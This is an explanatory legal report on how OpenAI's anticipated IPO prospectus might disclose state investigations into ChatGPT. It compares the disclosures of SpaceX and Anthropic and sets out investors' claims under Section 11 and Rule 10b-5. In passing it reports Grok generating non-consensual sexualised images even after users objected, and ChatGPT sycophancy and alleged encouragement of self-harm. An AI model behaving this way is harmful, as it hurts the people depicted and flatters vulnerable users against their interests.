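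Risk factors can also mislead by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2018 Google discovered that a software fault had exposed private data from hundreds of thousands of accounts on its social network, Google+. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators, and Google kept the fault secret. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors, which warned that privacy problems could harm the business, had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court in California ruled that warnings that present risks as purely future can mislead investors if some of those risks have already come true.

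The same court went further in 2023. Facebook had warned investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business, when it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. Facebook argued that the warning was accurate because its business had not yet suffered, but the court held that the statement could mislead even though nobody yet knew how much harm would follow. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without a decision, leaving the ruling in place.

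*Noto* and the Alphabet and Facebook rulings came early in the lawsuits, when judges assume that the shareholders' allegations are true, so none of them found that a company had committed fraud. Other courts are more forgiving. In a 2015 case about the restaurant company Yum Brands, an appeals court based in Ohio reasoned that risk warnings are by nature about the future and that readers don't expect them to describe current problems. But OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, where the court that decided the Alphabet and Facebook cases has jurisdiction, and its lawyers would be reckless to rely on the Ohio court's standard when drafting the prospectus.

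### Why OpenAI might want to say little

Some of what investors would like to know is confidential. OpenAI's view of its chances rests on advice from its lawyers, and if it published that advice, it could lose the right to withhold it from opponents in court. It might also have agreed with the attorneys general to keep parts of the inquiry private. But it can't claim that the whole matter is secret, because it has already confirmed the subpoena and some of the topics.

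The company also doesn't know how the investigation will end, so predicting either a modest settlement or a lawsuit for billions could mislead investors. The law does not require a prediction. In the Goldman case, Crotty wrote that companies need not predict that an investigation will lead to charges.

OpenAI's lawyers will probably worry most about admissions. If the prospectus conceded that ChatGPT had encouraged users to harm themselves, the families and states suing the company would soon quote it in their court filings. A published estimate of the likely settlement would show the states how much the company was prepared to pay. According to Crotty, the securities laws do not require a company to accuse itself of wrongdoing, so OpenAI can report the states' allegations without agreeing with them.

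These are good reasons to leave out predictions and legal analysis, but not the facts. Being specific would also help protect OpenAI from lawsuits. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, courts can dismiss complaints about an optimistic forecast if the company published clear warnings alongside it. Companies that are already public also have a similar protection created by Congress, but it does not cover IPOs. OpenAI would have to rely on the courts' doctrine, under which a vague warning offers little protection.

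### Three ways to write the disclosure

The three passages below are invented. They assume that OpenAI is publishing its prospectus in 2027 and that little has changed since December 2026.

The first is hypothetical:

> Government authorities may investigate our products or business practices. Any such investigation could be expensive and could harm our reputation.

This passage would be indefensible because New York has already served a subpoena and ten states have sued, so the word "may" misleads readers, as in the Alphabet and Facebook cases. The passage could also appear in almost any technology company's prospectus, and Item 105 discourages generic risks.

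The second is factual but bare:

> In June 2026, we received a subpoena from the Attorney General of New York. We are cooperating with the investigation and cannot predict its outcome.

This passage may be entirely true, and it resembles Goldman's disclosure about the investigation it faced. If no state had indicated that it planned to sue over the matters in the subpoena, OpenAI could argue that Item 103 required nothing more about the investigation itself. But the passage falls short of Item 105 because it does not explain how the inquiry could affect the business. It also names only New York, so a reader who had missed the news would think only one state was involved. If New York had told OpenAI that it was preparing a lawsuit, the remark about cooperating would be a half-truth.

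The third is specific:

> In June 2026, the Attorney General of New York, acting with other states, served us with a subpoena concerning advertising, user engagement, personal and health data, our treatment of minors and seniors, and sycophancy in our models. Nine states have sued us over similar subjects, and California has sued us over a security incident. These matters could result in substantial penalties and in orders that restrict how we train our models, use conversations, sell advertising or verify users' ages. Any of these restrictions could reduce our revenue or delay new products. We dispute the claims against us. We have not recorded a loss for the New York investigation because we do not consider one probable, and we cannot estimate the range of reasonably possible losses.

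This one would probably satisfy Item 105. Investors can see what the states are interested in and how the outcome could affect revenue, and the last sentence states the company's position under the accounting rule. OpenAI does not admit anything or make a forecast. Its separate legal proceedings section would still have to give the courts, dates and demands for the material lawsuits.

If OpenAI had offered the states money a week before investors bought their shares, its statement that it did not consider a loss probable would almost certainly be false. Investors would also lack the figures they need to judge the larger risk, which is restrictions on advertising or on use by minors. They could estimate what those restrictions would cost if OpenAI disclosed what share of its revenue comes from advertising and how many of its users are under 18.

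## Who can sue if the prospectus says too little?

If OpenAI's prospectus left out something important about the states' investigation, anyone who bought shares in the IPO could sue without proving that the company meant to mislead them. Its directors, senior executives and banks could also be liable unless they proved they had checked the document properly. People who bought later would often have to sue under a fraud rule that requires much more proof.

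### What investors must show under Section 11

The main claim comes from Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, titled *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* in the U.S. Code. It applies if, on the day the registration statement took effect, it misstated a material fact or omitted one that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Investors generally don't have to show that they relied on the document or even read it.

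An investor who knew about the omission when buying cannot recover, but the defendant has to prove that the investor knew. OpenAI could raise this defense about New York's subpoena, but not about facts that only the company and the states knew, such as a private warning that New York was about to sue.

The investor can bring the claim against:

- the company
- everyone who signed the registration statement
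- every director, and anyone it names, with their consent, as about to become one
- the underwriters, the banks that sell the shares to investors
- accountants and other experts, for the parts they prepared or certified

The chief executive and finance chief must sign the registration statement, so Sam Altman and Sarah Friar could be sued personally if they still held those jobs. OpenAI's auditor could be sued over the note about possible losses in the audited accounts, but not over the risk factors. Each defendant can generally be made to pay the full damages, with two main exceptions. Outside directors usually pay only their share unless they knew about the problem, and an underwriter's liability is normally limited to the total price of the shares it sold.

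The company itself is liable even for an honest mistake. Suppose the lawyers dealing with New York learned that a lawsuit was coming and forgot to tell the lawyers drafting the prospectus. OpenAI would still have to compensate investors if the omission was material.

Section 11 protects people who buy on the stock market as well as those who buy from the banks, but only if they can trace their shares to the offering. The Supreme Court confirmed this requirement in 2023 in a case about the messaging company Slack. Tracing is easy while the IPO shares are the only ones trading, but it becomes very hard once employees and early investors can sell too, typically after about six months. If OpenAI sold $80 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, those shares would make up about 6 per cent of the company, and a later buyer could rarely prove that a particular share was one of them.

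Investors must sue within a year of when they discovered the problem or should have discovered it, and within three years of the offering. For a listing in June 2027, the final deadline would be June 2030. If the states' case moved at the pace of the one against Meta's Instagram, it would not settle until early 2031, so investors who waited for the outcome would be too late to sue.

### Roadshow remarks and Section 12(a)(2)

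Section 12(a)(2) of the same Act lets buyers sue whoever sold them the shares by means of a misleading prospectus or oral statement. For example, it could cover a roadshow presentation in which an executive called the states' investigation routine while knowing that New York was preparing a complaint. The buyer can return the shares for the purchase price plus interest, less any income received from them, or claim damages if they have already sold. The seller has a defense if it proves that it did not know about the error and could not have found it with reasonable care.

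The Supreme Court limited this claim to public offerings in 1995, so it would not help the investors who bought shares privately in November 2026.

### Why fraud is harder to prove

Anyone who buys or sells the shares can sue under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general fraud rule, even if they cannot trace the shares to the IPO. They have to show that the defendant intended to deceive them or was reckless, meaning that the danger of misleading investors was so obvious that the defendant must have known about it.

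That could be a serious obstacle in a company as large as OpenAI. A safety researcher might have written a damning report about sycophancy that the executives who approved the prospectus never saw. Their ignorance would not protect the company under Section 11, but it might under Rule 10b-5.

The rule also does not cover pure silence, which was the issue in the Macquarie case. Macquarie owned a business that stored a heavy fuel oil containing about 3 per cent sulphur. International regulators had decided to cap the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5 per cent from 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. Its shares fell 41 per cent in 2018 when it announced that customers were renting less storage. Shareholders argued that the company had broken Rule 10b-5 by not disclosing a known trend under Item 303.

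In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court ruled that shareholders cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) solely because a company left out information required by Item 303. The rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions, so shareholders must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. Section 11 does not require them to identify such a statement if the rules required the company to disclose the missing fact. The SEC can punish a company for violating Item 303 even if investors cannot sue.

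For OpenAI, this difference would matter most after the IPO. Investors could sue under Section 11 if the prospectus left out a material fact about the investigation that Item 105 or Item 303 required. If a later annual report left out the same fact, they would usually have to identify a half-truth, meaning a statement in the report that the omission made misleading. They might well find one, since the report would probably mention OpenAI's safeguards.

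| | Section 11 | Section 12(a)(2) | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering | Buyers in the offering | Anyone who bought or sold |
| Intent or recklessness needed | No | No | Yes |
| Covers silence about a required fact | Yes | Only if it makes a statement misleading | Only if it makes a statement misleading |
| Who must explain why the price fell | Defendant | Defendant | Investor |
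| Final deadline | Three years after the offering | Three years after the sale | Five years after the violation |

### "We believe we comply with the law"

Companies often describe their legal position as a belief, and the Supreme Court has decided when that protects them. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it took kickbacks from those manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued it under Section 11.

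The Supreme Court ruled in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But an opinion can mislead by omission, because investors expect a company to have some basis for it. The Court gave the example of "We believe our conduct is lawful," which could mislead if the company had not consulted a lawyer, had ignored its lawyers' advice, or knew that the federal government took the opposite view. A company does not have to disclose every doubt, though. If one junior lawyer disagreed with six senior colleagues, leaving that out would not make the opinion misleading.

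Ten states have sued OpenAI, so it knows that several governments disagree with it. It could still say that it believes ChatGPT complies with consumer protection law, as long as it described those lawsuits nearby and based the statement on sound legal advice.

The same reasoning applies to less obvious opinions, such as a statement that OpenAI does not consider a loss "probable". That statement would mislead investors if the company's outside lawyers had just advised it to expect a large settlement. To challenge it, investors would still have to find specific facts, which the Court called "no small task".

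### How much investors could recover

Section 11 damages start with the price the investor paid, up to the offering price. The court then subtracts what the shares were worth on the day the investor sued, or the sale price if the investor had already sold them. If the investor sells after suing, for more than the shares were worth on that day, the court subtracts the sale price instead, which reduces the damages.

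In this invented example, OpenAI sells shares at $100. They rise to $120, then fall to $85 along with other AI stocks. A newspaper then reports that New York had told OpenAI before the IPO that the state was preparing to sue. The prospectus did not mention this. The shares fall to $70 on the day of the report, and investors sue the next morning.

| Investor | Paid | What they did | Loss | Section 11 damages before any defence |
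|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $100 | Still holds at $70 | $30 | $30 |
| Ben | $120 | Still holds at $70 | $50 | $30 |
| Carla | $100 | Sold at $85 before the report | $15 | $15 |
| Dev | $100 | Sold at $90 after suing | $10 | $10 |
| Ella | $100 | Sold at $55 after suing | $45 | $30 |

If OpenAI can prove that something other than the omission caused part of a loss, it does not have to pay for that part. Carla would probably get nothing, because she sold before anyone knew about the omission. Ana's damages would fall to $15, since the first $15 of her loss came from the general decline.

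The cause of the last $15 might be harder to establish. Suppose OpenAI had also published disappointing user figures on the day of the report. If it could prove that the figures caused $10 of the fall, Ana would receive the other $5. If nobody could separate the two causes, she would receive the full $15, because Section 11 puts the burden of proof on the defendant. In a Rule 10b-5 case, the same uncertainty could leave her with nothing.

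The total could be very large. If OpenAI sold 800 million shares at $100, about as much stock as Anthropic sold, and every buyer were in Ana's position, the claim would be:

800 million × $15 = $12 billion

That is more than five times the $2.3 billion that OpenAI would pay the states if it gave up the same share of its annualised revenue as Meta did. Leaving out bad news about the investigation could cost the company more than the investigation itself. OpenAI would probably pay much less than this example suggests, because some buyers would have sold early and shareholder cases usually settle for a fraction of the claimed loss. The example also assumes that the shares fall 18 per cent in one day, more than the 13 per cent that Goldman Sachs's shares fell when the SEC sued it in 2010.

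### When shares fall on news of an investigation

Most cases on this question have arisen under Rule 10b-5, which requires investors to link their loss to the truth coming out. Three decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that decided the Alphabet and Facebook cases, are particularly relevant to OpenAI.

In *Loos v. Immersion* (2014), shares in a maker of touch-feedback technology fell 23 per cent after it announced an internal investigation into how it had recorded revenue. The court held that the announcement alone was not enough to show that the alleged fraud had caused the loss, because investors had learned only that the company might have done something wrong. The fall reflected their guesses about what the investigation would find.

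The court reached a different result in *Lloyd v. CVB Financial* (2016), because more information followed. A California bank had reassured investors about its largest borrower. Its shares fell 22 per cent after it disclosed an SEC subpoena about its lending. When it wrote off part of that borrower's debt a month later, the price hardly moved. The court thought this suggested that investors had guessed the truth when they heard about the subpoena, so they could count the first fall as part of their loss.

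In the BofI case (2020), a former internal auditor sued an online bank, alleging widespread wrongdoing, and the bank's shares fell about 30 per cent. The court ruled that credible allegations can reveal the truth to the market even if no one later confirms them. It gave less weight to blog posts by anonymous authors who relied on public information and stood to gain if the shares fell.

Under these decisions, if another state subpoenaed OpenAI after it went public, news of the subpoena would not support a fraud claim without later evidence of a specific deception. A detailed state complaint that quoted internal documents would help investors more, because it would resemble the auditor's lawsuit, but investors would still need to show that an earlier statement had been misleading. If the prospectus had fairly described the risk of a lawsuit, a fall in the share price when the states sued would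 reflect a risk that OpenAI had already disclosed.

### What the banks will want to know

Every defendant except the company can raise a due diligence defence to a Section 11 claim by showing that they made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe the registration statement. The standard of reasonableness is that of a prudent person managing their own property. Underwriters don't have to repeat the auditor's work on the audited accounts, but they lose the defence if they had reason to doubt that work.

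Taking a company's word is not enough to protect underwriters from liability. In the leading case, *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), the underwriters of a bowling-alley builder had accepted management's answers without checking them against the company's contracts and records, and the judge rejected their defence. In 2004, another judge held that banks selling bonds for the telecoms company WorldCom could not rely on its audited accounts if there were warning signs. The banks later settled for about $6 billion.

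A subpoena from New York is an obvious warning sign, so OpenAI's underwriters would probably ask about:

- **Its scope.** They would want the full subpoena, including the detailed requests, the period it covers, any changes New York had agreed to and the names of the other states.
- **Internal safety documents.** The most important would be sycophancy tests, errors in age prediction, and staff objections before releases such as the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The banks would compare these with the prospectus's description of ChatGPT's safeguards.
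- **Talks with the states.** They would ask whether any state had threatened to sue, proposed changes to ChatGPT or discussed a payment.
- **Possible losses.** They would ask how OpenAI had decided whether to record a loss, what its insurance covered, and how much revenue it would lose if it had to restrict advertising or teenagers' accounts.

The banks would normally repeat the important questions just before pricing and again before the sale closed. A satisfactory answer in April would not protect them if New York had threatened to sue in June.

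### How evidence passes between states and investors

The underwriters can ask OpenAI for its lawyers' analysis of the investigation, but the company would be wise not to hand it over. Sharing confidential legal advice with an outsider can end the privilege that lets a company withhold it from opponents in court. In 1982, a federal appeals court in New York ruled that a company had lost privilege over an internal report on possible illegal payments by letting its underwriter's lawyer read it. OpenAI's lawyers would probably answer the underwriters' questions in person and stick to facts where they could.

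Giving privileged documents to the attorneys general carries a similar risk. The appeals court that covers California ruled in 2012 that a person who voluntarily gives the government privileged material usually loses the privilege against everyone else, even if the government promised to keep it confidential. If OpenAI shared a favourable internal investigation with New York to speed up a settlement, shareholders could later demand the same report.

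Ordinary business records are not privileged, so shareholders may eventually obtain many of the documents that OpenAI gives the states. A 1995 law usually stops them from demanding documents until a judge has decided that their case can proceed. A state's complaint can help them reach that point by quoting internal emails or test results. The pension funds in *Omnicare* used this approach. According to the Supreme Court, their complaint cited the federal government's lawsuits and a warning from one of the company's lawyers that a contract carried "a heightened risk" of liability.

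The states can also use the prospectus as evidence. If OpenAI disclosed that it had known since early 2025 that training on users' approval could make ChatGPT more sycophantic, Colorado could cite that statement to argue that the company acted knowingly. A state could also use figures for users under 18 to help count violations, and advertising revenue to help calculate the profits to recover.

OpenAI will also have to keep its arguments consistent. If it told the states in negotiations that strict age checks would ruin its business, but its prospectus had described the same checks as a minor risk, both the states and the shareholders would want to compare the two statements. Confidentiality agreements and the rules of evidence limit the use of settlement talks in court, but the rules of evidence mainly stop people from using an offer to prove that a claim is valid. Investors might still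 be able to use an offer to show what OpenAI knew when it published the prospectus.

### Forecasts

The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* excludes forecasts "made in connection with an initial public offering" from the safe harbour Congress created for public companies. The safe harbour therefore would not cover a prediction in OpenAI's prospectus that the investigation would not hurt growth. Rose writes in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA’s Safe Harbor* that companies going public avoid publishing projections because the risk of liability is too great.

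The SEC could change the exclusion by rule or order. In May 2026 Atkins asked staff to recommend ways to modernise IPOs and invited public comments until 27 July, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Announces IPO Modernization Initiative* (2026). The agency does not appear to have extended the safe harbour to IPOs by early December. Even after listing, OpenAI could not use the safe harbour for estimates in its audited accounts, including any of what the states' claims might cost.

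### Could OpenAI prevent class actions?

An investor who held 50 shares and lost $15 on each, as Ana did, would have a claim worth $750, which would not pay for a lawyer, let alone an expert on share prices. So small investors depend on class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position. A company can try to block these by requiring each shareholder to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

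The SEC used to discourage mandatory arbitration clauses in IPOs. Under a policy it approved on 17 September 2025, such a clause no longer affects its decision on when a registration statement can take effect (Brightwell, Simmerman and Salceda, 2025, *SEC Issues Policy Statement Clarifying View on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions*). Staff will look at whether the company has disclosed the clause adequately, according to the policy as quoted in Fenwick's *SEC Weighs in on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions*.

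SpaceX has already tested the new policy with IPO terms that ban class actions and require disputes to go to arbitration or the Texas Business Court. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reported that lawyers expected a court challenge, and that the company could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

OpenAI's for-profit company is incorporated in Delaware. The state barred companies from forcing shareholders to arbitrate claims under Delaware corporate law in 2015 and federal securities claims in 2025, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Past, Present, and Likely Future of Shareholder Arbitration* (2026). The 2025 provision, section 115(c), requires companies to let shareholders bring certain claims in at least one Delaware court.

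In *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (2026), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, two lawyers argued that this does not amount to a ban because the text never mentions arbitration. *Rebuttal to “Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses”* (2026), published there eight days later, pointed out that Delaware's corporate lawyers had generally read it as a ban, and that Atkins had called it "a giant step backward". The rebuttal is more convincing, since a right to go to court means little if the company can force every shareholder into arbitration.

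Federal law might override Delaware's ban. The Federal Arbitration Act generally prevents states from singling out arbitration agreements for hostile treatment, but the SEC declined to decide whether the Act overrides the Delaware provision, according to LexBlog's *SEC chairman urges Delaware to allow arbitration provisions* (2025). Legal scholars Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock concluded that clauses covering shareholders' direct claims are "either invalid or of uncertain validity" under current law, in an abstract published in October in Legal Theory Blog's *Kahan & Rock on Delaware’s Newest Dilemma* (2026). They expect some states to change their laws to allow such clauses, and think Delaware will have to respond.

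If OpenAI mainly wants to avoid fighting the same case in several state courts, it has a safer option, which is to require that Securities Act claims go to federal court. Delaware's highest court has allowed companies to do this, according to The Oklahoma Bar Journal (2026). Investors could still bring a class action in federal court.

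## How did SpaceX and Anthropic tell investors about government investigations?

SpaceX stated as fact that authorities were investigating its chatbot, Grok, but in its main warning it named only two of them, neither of them a US state. Anthropic told investors about its court fight with the Department of War and warned that a wider political backlash was possible. Each company then sold at least $75 billion of shares. OpenAI could borrow from their wording, but their successful sales are weak evidence of how an investigation into ChatGPT would affect OpenAI's share price.

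### SpaceX's warning about Grok

On 2 February 2026, SpaceX bought xAI, which owned Grok and the social network X. Over the previous few months, people had used Grok to make sexualised images of women and sometimes children. One group of researchers estimated the total at about 3 million, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery* (2026). Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. xAI announced restrictions in January, but Reuters found in February that Grok still produced sexualised images even after users warned it that the people shown had not consented.

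SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed nine days before the company's shares began trading, disclosed that American and foreign regulators and law enforcement agencies were investigating it. The investigations concerned allegations that people had used its AI products to make explicit images without consent, or sexualised content representing children. SpaceX said it was also defending lawsuits over the same allegations, including proposed class actions.

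SpaceX's prospectus named two authorities. The Irish Data Protection Commission, which regulates xAI's handling of personal data in Europe, had opened a large inquiry in February into Grok's use of Europeans' data, including children's. The US Federal Trade Commission was asking xAI and other technology companies how they had tested the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. OpenAI received the same request in 2025, so its prospectus may also have to mention that inquiry.

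SpaceX was much less specific about US states. Reuters listed California among the places with open investigations in April. Law360's *Gibson Dunn Sullivan Cromwell Lead SpaceX XAI Merger* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had demanded that xAI immediately stop the creation and distribution of sexualised deepfakes. In January, 35 attorneys general had written to xAI about the images. The risk factor mentions California and New York only as states that have passed AI laws, so an investor who read it would not have learned that California was investigating Grok. For details of particular cases, SpaceX referred readers to its legal proceedings section and the notes to its accounts.

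Item 105, the SEC's rule on risk factors, does not require a company to list every authority that has contacted it, so this was probably enough for the risk section. SpaceX took more of a chance in describing Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode, which *SpaceX Warns That Grok's NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026) called "officially a risk factor". SpaceX warned that the modes could lead to "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", months after such images had spread across X. Alphabet got into trouble for describing as a future risk something that had already happened, but SpaceX has a better defence because it disclosed the investigations in the next paragraph.

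In the risk factor, SpaceX wrote only of "allegations" and of what might happen, and did not concede that Grok had made the images. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, wrongly says SpaceX disclosed that Grok generated explicit images, including some involving minors. OpenAI could likewise describe the states' claims without accepting them.

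The most serious consequence SpaceX described was "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". SpaceX did not name the markets in that passage, but Reuters pointed to Brazil, which blocked X in 2024 after the company refused to obey a judge's order. Elsewhere in the prospectus, SpaceX said Brazil's Supreme Court had also frozen the assets of Starlink, its satellite internet business, over alleged violations by X. SpaceX did not own X then, but it does now, so a dispute over Grok could plausibly spread to the rest of the company.

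Reuters obtained its copy of SpaceX's prospectus in April, about four weeks before the company filed publicly. The passages Reuters quoted on the investigations and on market access appear word for word in the June version. OpenAI said in June that it expected news of its own submission to leak, and SpaceX's experience suggests the draft itself could leak too.

SpaceX also included sycophancy in a long list of AI risks, alongside bias, toxicity and misinformation. That may have been enough disclosure for a company with no known investigation into the subject. OpenAI has received a subpoena that reportedly covers sycophancy, so it would need to explain what the states want to know and what a restriction on training could cost.

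Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, considered the xAI disclosures among the most comprehensive accounts of the regulatory risks facing a large AI platform. Swift wrote this in May, before Anthropic had published anything comparable.

### What the $530 million was for

Several reports linked SpaceX's filing to a litigation reserve of about $530 million. A reserve, or accrual, is an amount a company has already recorded as a loss because it expects to pay it.

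The figure is plausible, but it is not the expected cost of the Grok investigations. Particle.news' *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok’s Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk* put the reserve at roughly $530 million and tied it only "in part" to complaints about Grok's images. The OECD's summary put it at more than $500 million and attributed all of it to the images. Both are secondary sources, and neither breaks the total down by case.

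SpaceX's first quarterly report as a listed company, published on 4 August, supports the broader reading. The company had set aside $354 million for losses "that are probable and reasonably estimable", according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) described disputes over privacy, content moderation and patents as well as Grok's sexualised images.

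If both totals are right, the reserve fell by about $176 million, or a third, in less than three months. SpaceX might have paid some claims or lowered its estimates. An investigation at an early stage usually adds nothing to a reserve, so the fall does not show that the investigations had become less serious, and SpaceX could face a large fine over Grok that neither total included.

Likewise, if OpenAI reserved nothing for the New York investigation, that would mean only that the company did not yet consider a loss probable or could not estimate one.

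### The complaint about xAI's founders

The main public complaint about SpaceX's disclosure came from SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds linked to trade unions. The group wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, and commissioners on 16 June, four days after the listing. Its complaint was not about investigations. The group owned no SpaceX shares and had already criticised the company's governance.

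According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026), SOC complained that SpaceX had not disclosed that most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March. SpaceX had also left out a post in which Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SOC argued that these events should have made SpaceX consider an impairment test, an accounting check on whether an asset is still worth its recorded value. The February deal had valued xAI at $250 billion.

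SOC had a good point about the departures. SpaceX disclosed "changes in personnel" and wrote that "continued turnover" might hurt morale, which implies that people were already leaving. But much of xAI's founding team had already gone, and SpaceX still listed "leadership turnover" among the things its AI plans "may nevertheless experience", which a reader could easily have taken for a routine caution.

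The accounting argument is weaker because SpaceX stated that it and xAI were under common control when they merged. In such a merger, the buyer generally records the assets at their existing book value, not the purchase price, so SpaceX would not have had $250 billion of newly acquired xAI assets to write down. It could still have needed to test older assets for impairment, including any goodwill left from Musk's purchase of Twitter.

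The SEC declined to comment, and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Bloomberg. SOC said it would check the SEC's comment letters for signs that staff had asked about impairment, though the agency had already allowed the offering to go ahead.

### Anthropic's 93 pages

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. The risk factors begin on page 26 and take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Chakravorti (2026) put their length at 69,800 words in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. They would take nearly five hours to read at 240 words a minute.

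Anthropic's legal and political warnings are more useful for a comparison with OpenAI than its warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which received much of the press coverage. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told investors its position on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". This warning is about the future, and the word "disproportionate" favors Anthropic by implying that the government would be overreacting.

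By then, the government had already acted against Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a "supply-chain risk".

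Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided appeals court panel in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections.

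Anthropic warned investors about "disproportionate regulatory action" and also described the dispute, which gave them a concrete example of what it feared. The warning alone would have been misleading, because Anthropic already considered itself the victim of such action. It also described some of the dangers of its technology as things that had already happened, writing, for example, that criminals had "already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" with AI's help.

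Like OpenAI, Anthropic had received the attorneys general's letters of August and December 2025. The reported extracts from its prospectus do not show whether any state was investigating it when it filed. The coverage focused on Anthropic's dispute with the federal government.

Two critics thought Anthropic had said too little about the dangers of AI despite the length of its warnings. Chakravorti argued that it had written a lot about risks to shareholders but very little about risks to everyone else, and that AI companies should publish a second prospectus for the public. His complaint is mainly about securities law, which exists to inform people who buy shares. But it is also a partly fair criticism of Anthropic, because the company is a public benefit corporation and must weigh the interests of people its conduct affects.

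Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, to sound like a normal business. That criticism is closer to the concerns of securities law, since a company may mislead investors by playing down a danger it believes in. But Anthropic did tell investors that the danger existed and that people inside the company worried about it.

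### The disclosures side by side

| Company and matter | Fact or possibility? | Authority named? | Sum given? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX: investigations of Grok's images | Fact, though SpaceX described the conduct only as alleged | Not individually | No | Risk factors |
| SpaceX: inquiry into Grok's use of data | Fact | Irish Data Protection Commission | No | Risk factors |
| SpaceX: inquiry into chatbots and children | Fact | Federal Trade Commission | No | Risk factors |
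| SpaceX: lost access to markets | Has happened and could happen again | No | No | Risk factors |
| SpaceX: probable litigation losses | Loss already recorded | Not applicable to a total | About $530 million, according to secondary reports | Accounts |
| Anthropic: "supply-chain risk" designation | Fact | Department of War | None reported | Risk factors |
| Anthropic: backlash over its safety views | Possibility | No | None reported | Risk factors |

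Neither company is known to have estimated what a particular investigation might cost. OpenAI could probably leave out an estimate too, since its lawyers would argue that giving one could look like an admission and weaken its bargaining position. It would have more trouble copying SpaceX's vague reference to authorities in the United States. OpenAI has publicly confirmed New York's subpoena, and ten states have sued it, so omitting their names would keep nothing secret and would make the prospectus look evasive.

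SpaceX's wording is also an untested precedent. The SEC does not certify that a prospectus is complete when it lets an offering proceed, and SpaceX's ban on class actions makes it less likely that a court will examine the company's prospectus.

### How the offerings went

SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling about 556 million shares at $135 each. It also gave its banks an option to buy another 83 million, which would have brought the total to $86.25 billion if they bought them all. This is why some accounts of the offering give a figure above $85 billion.

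After the shares fell from their $202 peak to $153 on 25 June, people who bought in the offering were still 13 per cent ahead.

These prices also help explain why a disclosure lawsuit would have been pointless at that stage. An investor who paid $202 had lost $49 a share by 25 June, but Section 11 damages exclude anything paid above the $135 offering price, so they would have been zero even if SpaceX had left out something important. The final deadline for Section 11 claims is June 2029 for SpaceX and November 2029 for Anthropic, so the first few months are weak evidence of whether either prospectus was good enough.

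In its offering, Anthropic sold about 956 million shares at $83 each, raising roughly $79.4 billion before fees, and existing shareholders sold about $2 billion worth. The banks had 30 days to buy up to 147 million more shares, worth $12.2 billion at the offering price, if they chose to. By early December, the stock had been trading for less than three weeks, too short a time to judge how investors viewed the Pentagon dispute.

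Investors in both companies accepted limited control over management as well as legal risk. SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82 per cent of the votes after the offering. Anthropic gave a company controlled by its founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust could choose most of the board. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* noted the company's warning that shareholders might find it hard to replace directors and managers. If managers handled an investigation badly, ordinary shareholders could do little except sell. So many people bought anyway that demand for AI shares seems to have been strong, and this demand could have hidden any discount for legal risk.

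An open investigation therefore does not stop a large AI company from listing. But nobody can know what SpaceX would have raised if Grok had never made those images, or what Anthropic would have raised without the Pentagon's designation. The prices also reflected growth, interest rates and the founders' popularity.

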